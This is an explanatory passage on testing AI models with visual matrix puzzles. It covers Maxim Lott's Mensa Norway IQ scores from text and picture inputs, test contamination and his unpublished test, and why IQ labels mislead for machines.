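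Sule and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate written solutions to PuzzleVQA puzzles. Qwen3-VL-Flash's solutions reached the right answer 89% of the time but averaged only 50 out of 100 for logical consistency. Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were always right and averaged 90. The researchers had given both models the correct answers when using them to write training material. If the rated solutions came from that stage, their accuracy is weak evidence of the models' ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash may also favour Gemini 3 Pro's style because the two models belong to the same family.

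The study's title suggests that models see the figures but fail to find the rules. In one example that fits this description, a trained model correctly reported three overlapping circles with their numbers, then repeated the same partial rule about their sum until it ran out of space. But Sule and colleagues never tested perception separately, so wrong answers on other puzzles could have come from misread numbers. They mention a 2024 benchmark, MARVEL, that tests perception by pairing each puzzle with questions about what the picture contains. Its developers found models that solved a puzzle but failed the question about its contents, so even a correct answer does not prove that a model saw the figure properly.

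### Describing the Mensa test in words

The American journalist Maxim Lott tried to separate the two problems in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024). He had noticed in a test with pictures that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly but misread the figures, so he described a whole test in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could draw each puzzle.

The test was the free online one from Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. It has 35 visual puzzles and a 25-minute limit, and it gives scores from 85 to 145. GPT-4 had done too badly with pictures to get a score, but with descriptions it averaged 13 right answers, which corresponds to an IQ of 85.

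Lott extended the scale below 85 by subtracting three points for each further wrong answer. His later scores for models extend it above 145 in the same way, so that with c right answers

IQ = 85 + 3 × (c − 13)

Guessing among six options gives about 5.8 right answers and an IQ of 63.5. A perfect paper gives 151.

A score based on descriptions, like one based on FAIRAVEN's hand-coded panels, measures how well a model finds rules among objects that a person has picked out for it.

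Lott now runs a website, described in *Tracking AI*, that regularly tests models. According to *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal NetEase, some models on the site receive descriptions of the matrices and others receive the pictures. Each score is an average of the last seven attempts.

Models used to do much worse with pictures than with text. When Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) charted the site's results in June 2025, the top ten models were all working from text. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had answered all 35 questions correctly from the pictures in each of its last seven attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1 also had a perfect record. The ten models in the KAIST study are older, so their low scores on RAVEN pictures do not show what the best models can do now.

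Most models still did poorly on the last puzzles in the test. Nearly all solved the first ten, but only five solved number 35 and two solved number 33. The results do not list the relations used in those puzzles, so they cannot show whether relations that join more panels are harder for models.

### Why Lott keeps a second test offline

The Mensa Norway puzzles are public online, and models learn from internet text and images, so a model may have seen the puzzles or discussions of their answers during training. Researchers call this contamination, and a contaminated score partly measures memory.

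Lott therefore created a new set of questions and kept it off the internet. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that OpenAI's o1 solved 25 of the 35 public puzzles, an IQ of about 121 on Lott's scale. It also stayed well ahead of other models on the new questions, so its lead was unlikely to come only from memory.

| Model | Public test | Unpublished test |
|---|---|---|
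| o3 (2025) | 136 | 116 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 145 | 136 |

CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports a 20-point gap between o3's scores on that test and on an unpublished one. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could the unpublished test being harder. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the scores of people who had taken both tests without seeing either before.

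GPT-5.6's score of 136 dates from July 2026. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the model was the first to pass 130 on the unpublished test and that versions working from pictures scored the same. Claude Fable 5 came next with 130. The score of 145 on the public test dates from September. The smaller gap between the public and unpublished scores could mean newer models rely less on memory, but it would shrink anyway because public test scores can't go much above 145.

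High scores on unpublished questions are much better evidence of reasoning than high scores on public ones. But the questions aren't completely protected, because Lott sends them to a company's computers each time he tests its model. A model may also have practised on thousands of similar puzzles. That is less of a problem than knowing the answers, but most people who take the test have had no such practice.

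### What an IQ of 151 can mean for a machine

An IQ score is a rank among people. Psychologists set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, as Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* explains. Fewer than 1% of people reach 136, which is 2.4 standard deviations above average. GPT-5.6's score of 136 means that it did as well on these puzzles as someone in that group.

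A score of 151 is harder to interpret. On a normal curve, about one person in 3,000 would score that high, but the Mensa Norway test does not distinguish between people above 145. The points above 145 come from extrapolating at three points per question, not from comparing the models with people who scored 151.

A person's rank on a matrix test is useful because matrix scores correlate with scores on other mental tests. The KAIST results suggest that this pattern can be absent among AI models. Scores on the pictured puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 widely used benchmarks. A general factor explained 75% of the variation in ten of those benchmarks across 156 models, so models do differ in overall ability, but the pictured matrices did not measure it. The 0.09 figure is very uncertain, though, because it comes from only ten models, several of which were guessing.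 Across six of the models, the picture scores correlated strongly, at 0.87, with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual reasoning.

In 2023 a Finnish psychologist gave an early version of ChatGPT the verbal part of a Wechsler test, and it scored 155. But according to NetEase, it could not answer when asked for the name of the father of Sebastian's children, which a person with a verbal IQ of 155 would be very unlikely to miss. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human norms by building a profile of their abilities, which makes such unevenness easier to see than a single score does.

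The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) goes further and calls it fundamentally misleading to use human ability tests for AI, partly because developers can tune their models for a particular test. A rising score may then show only greater skill at that test. This objection is strongest against the IQ label. The number of puzzles solved is still informative without the label, especially on unpublished questions. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on puzzles shown as pictures is a large advance on GPT-4, which could not get a score on them at all.
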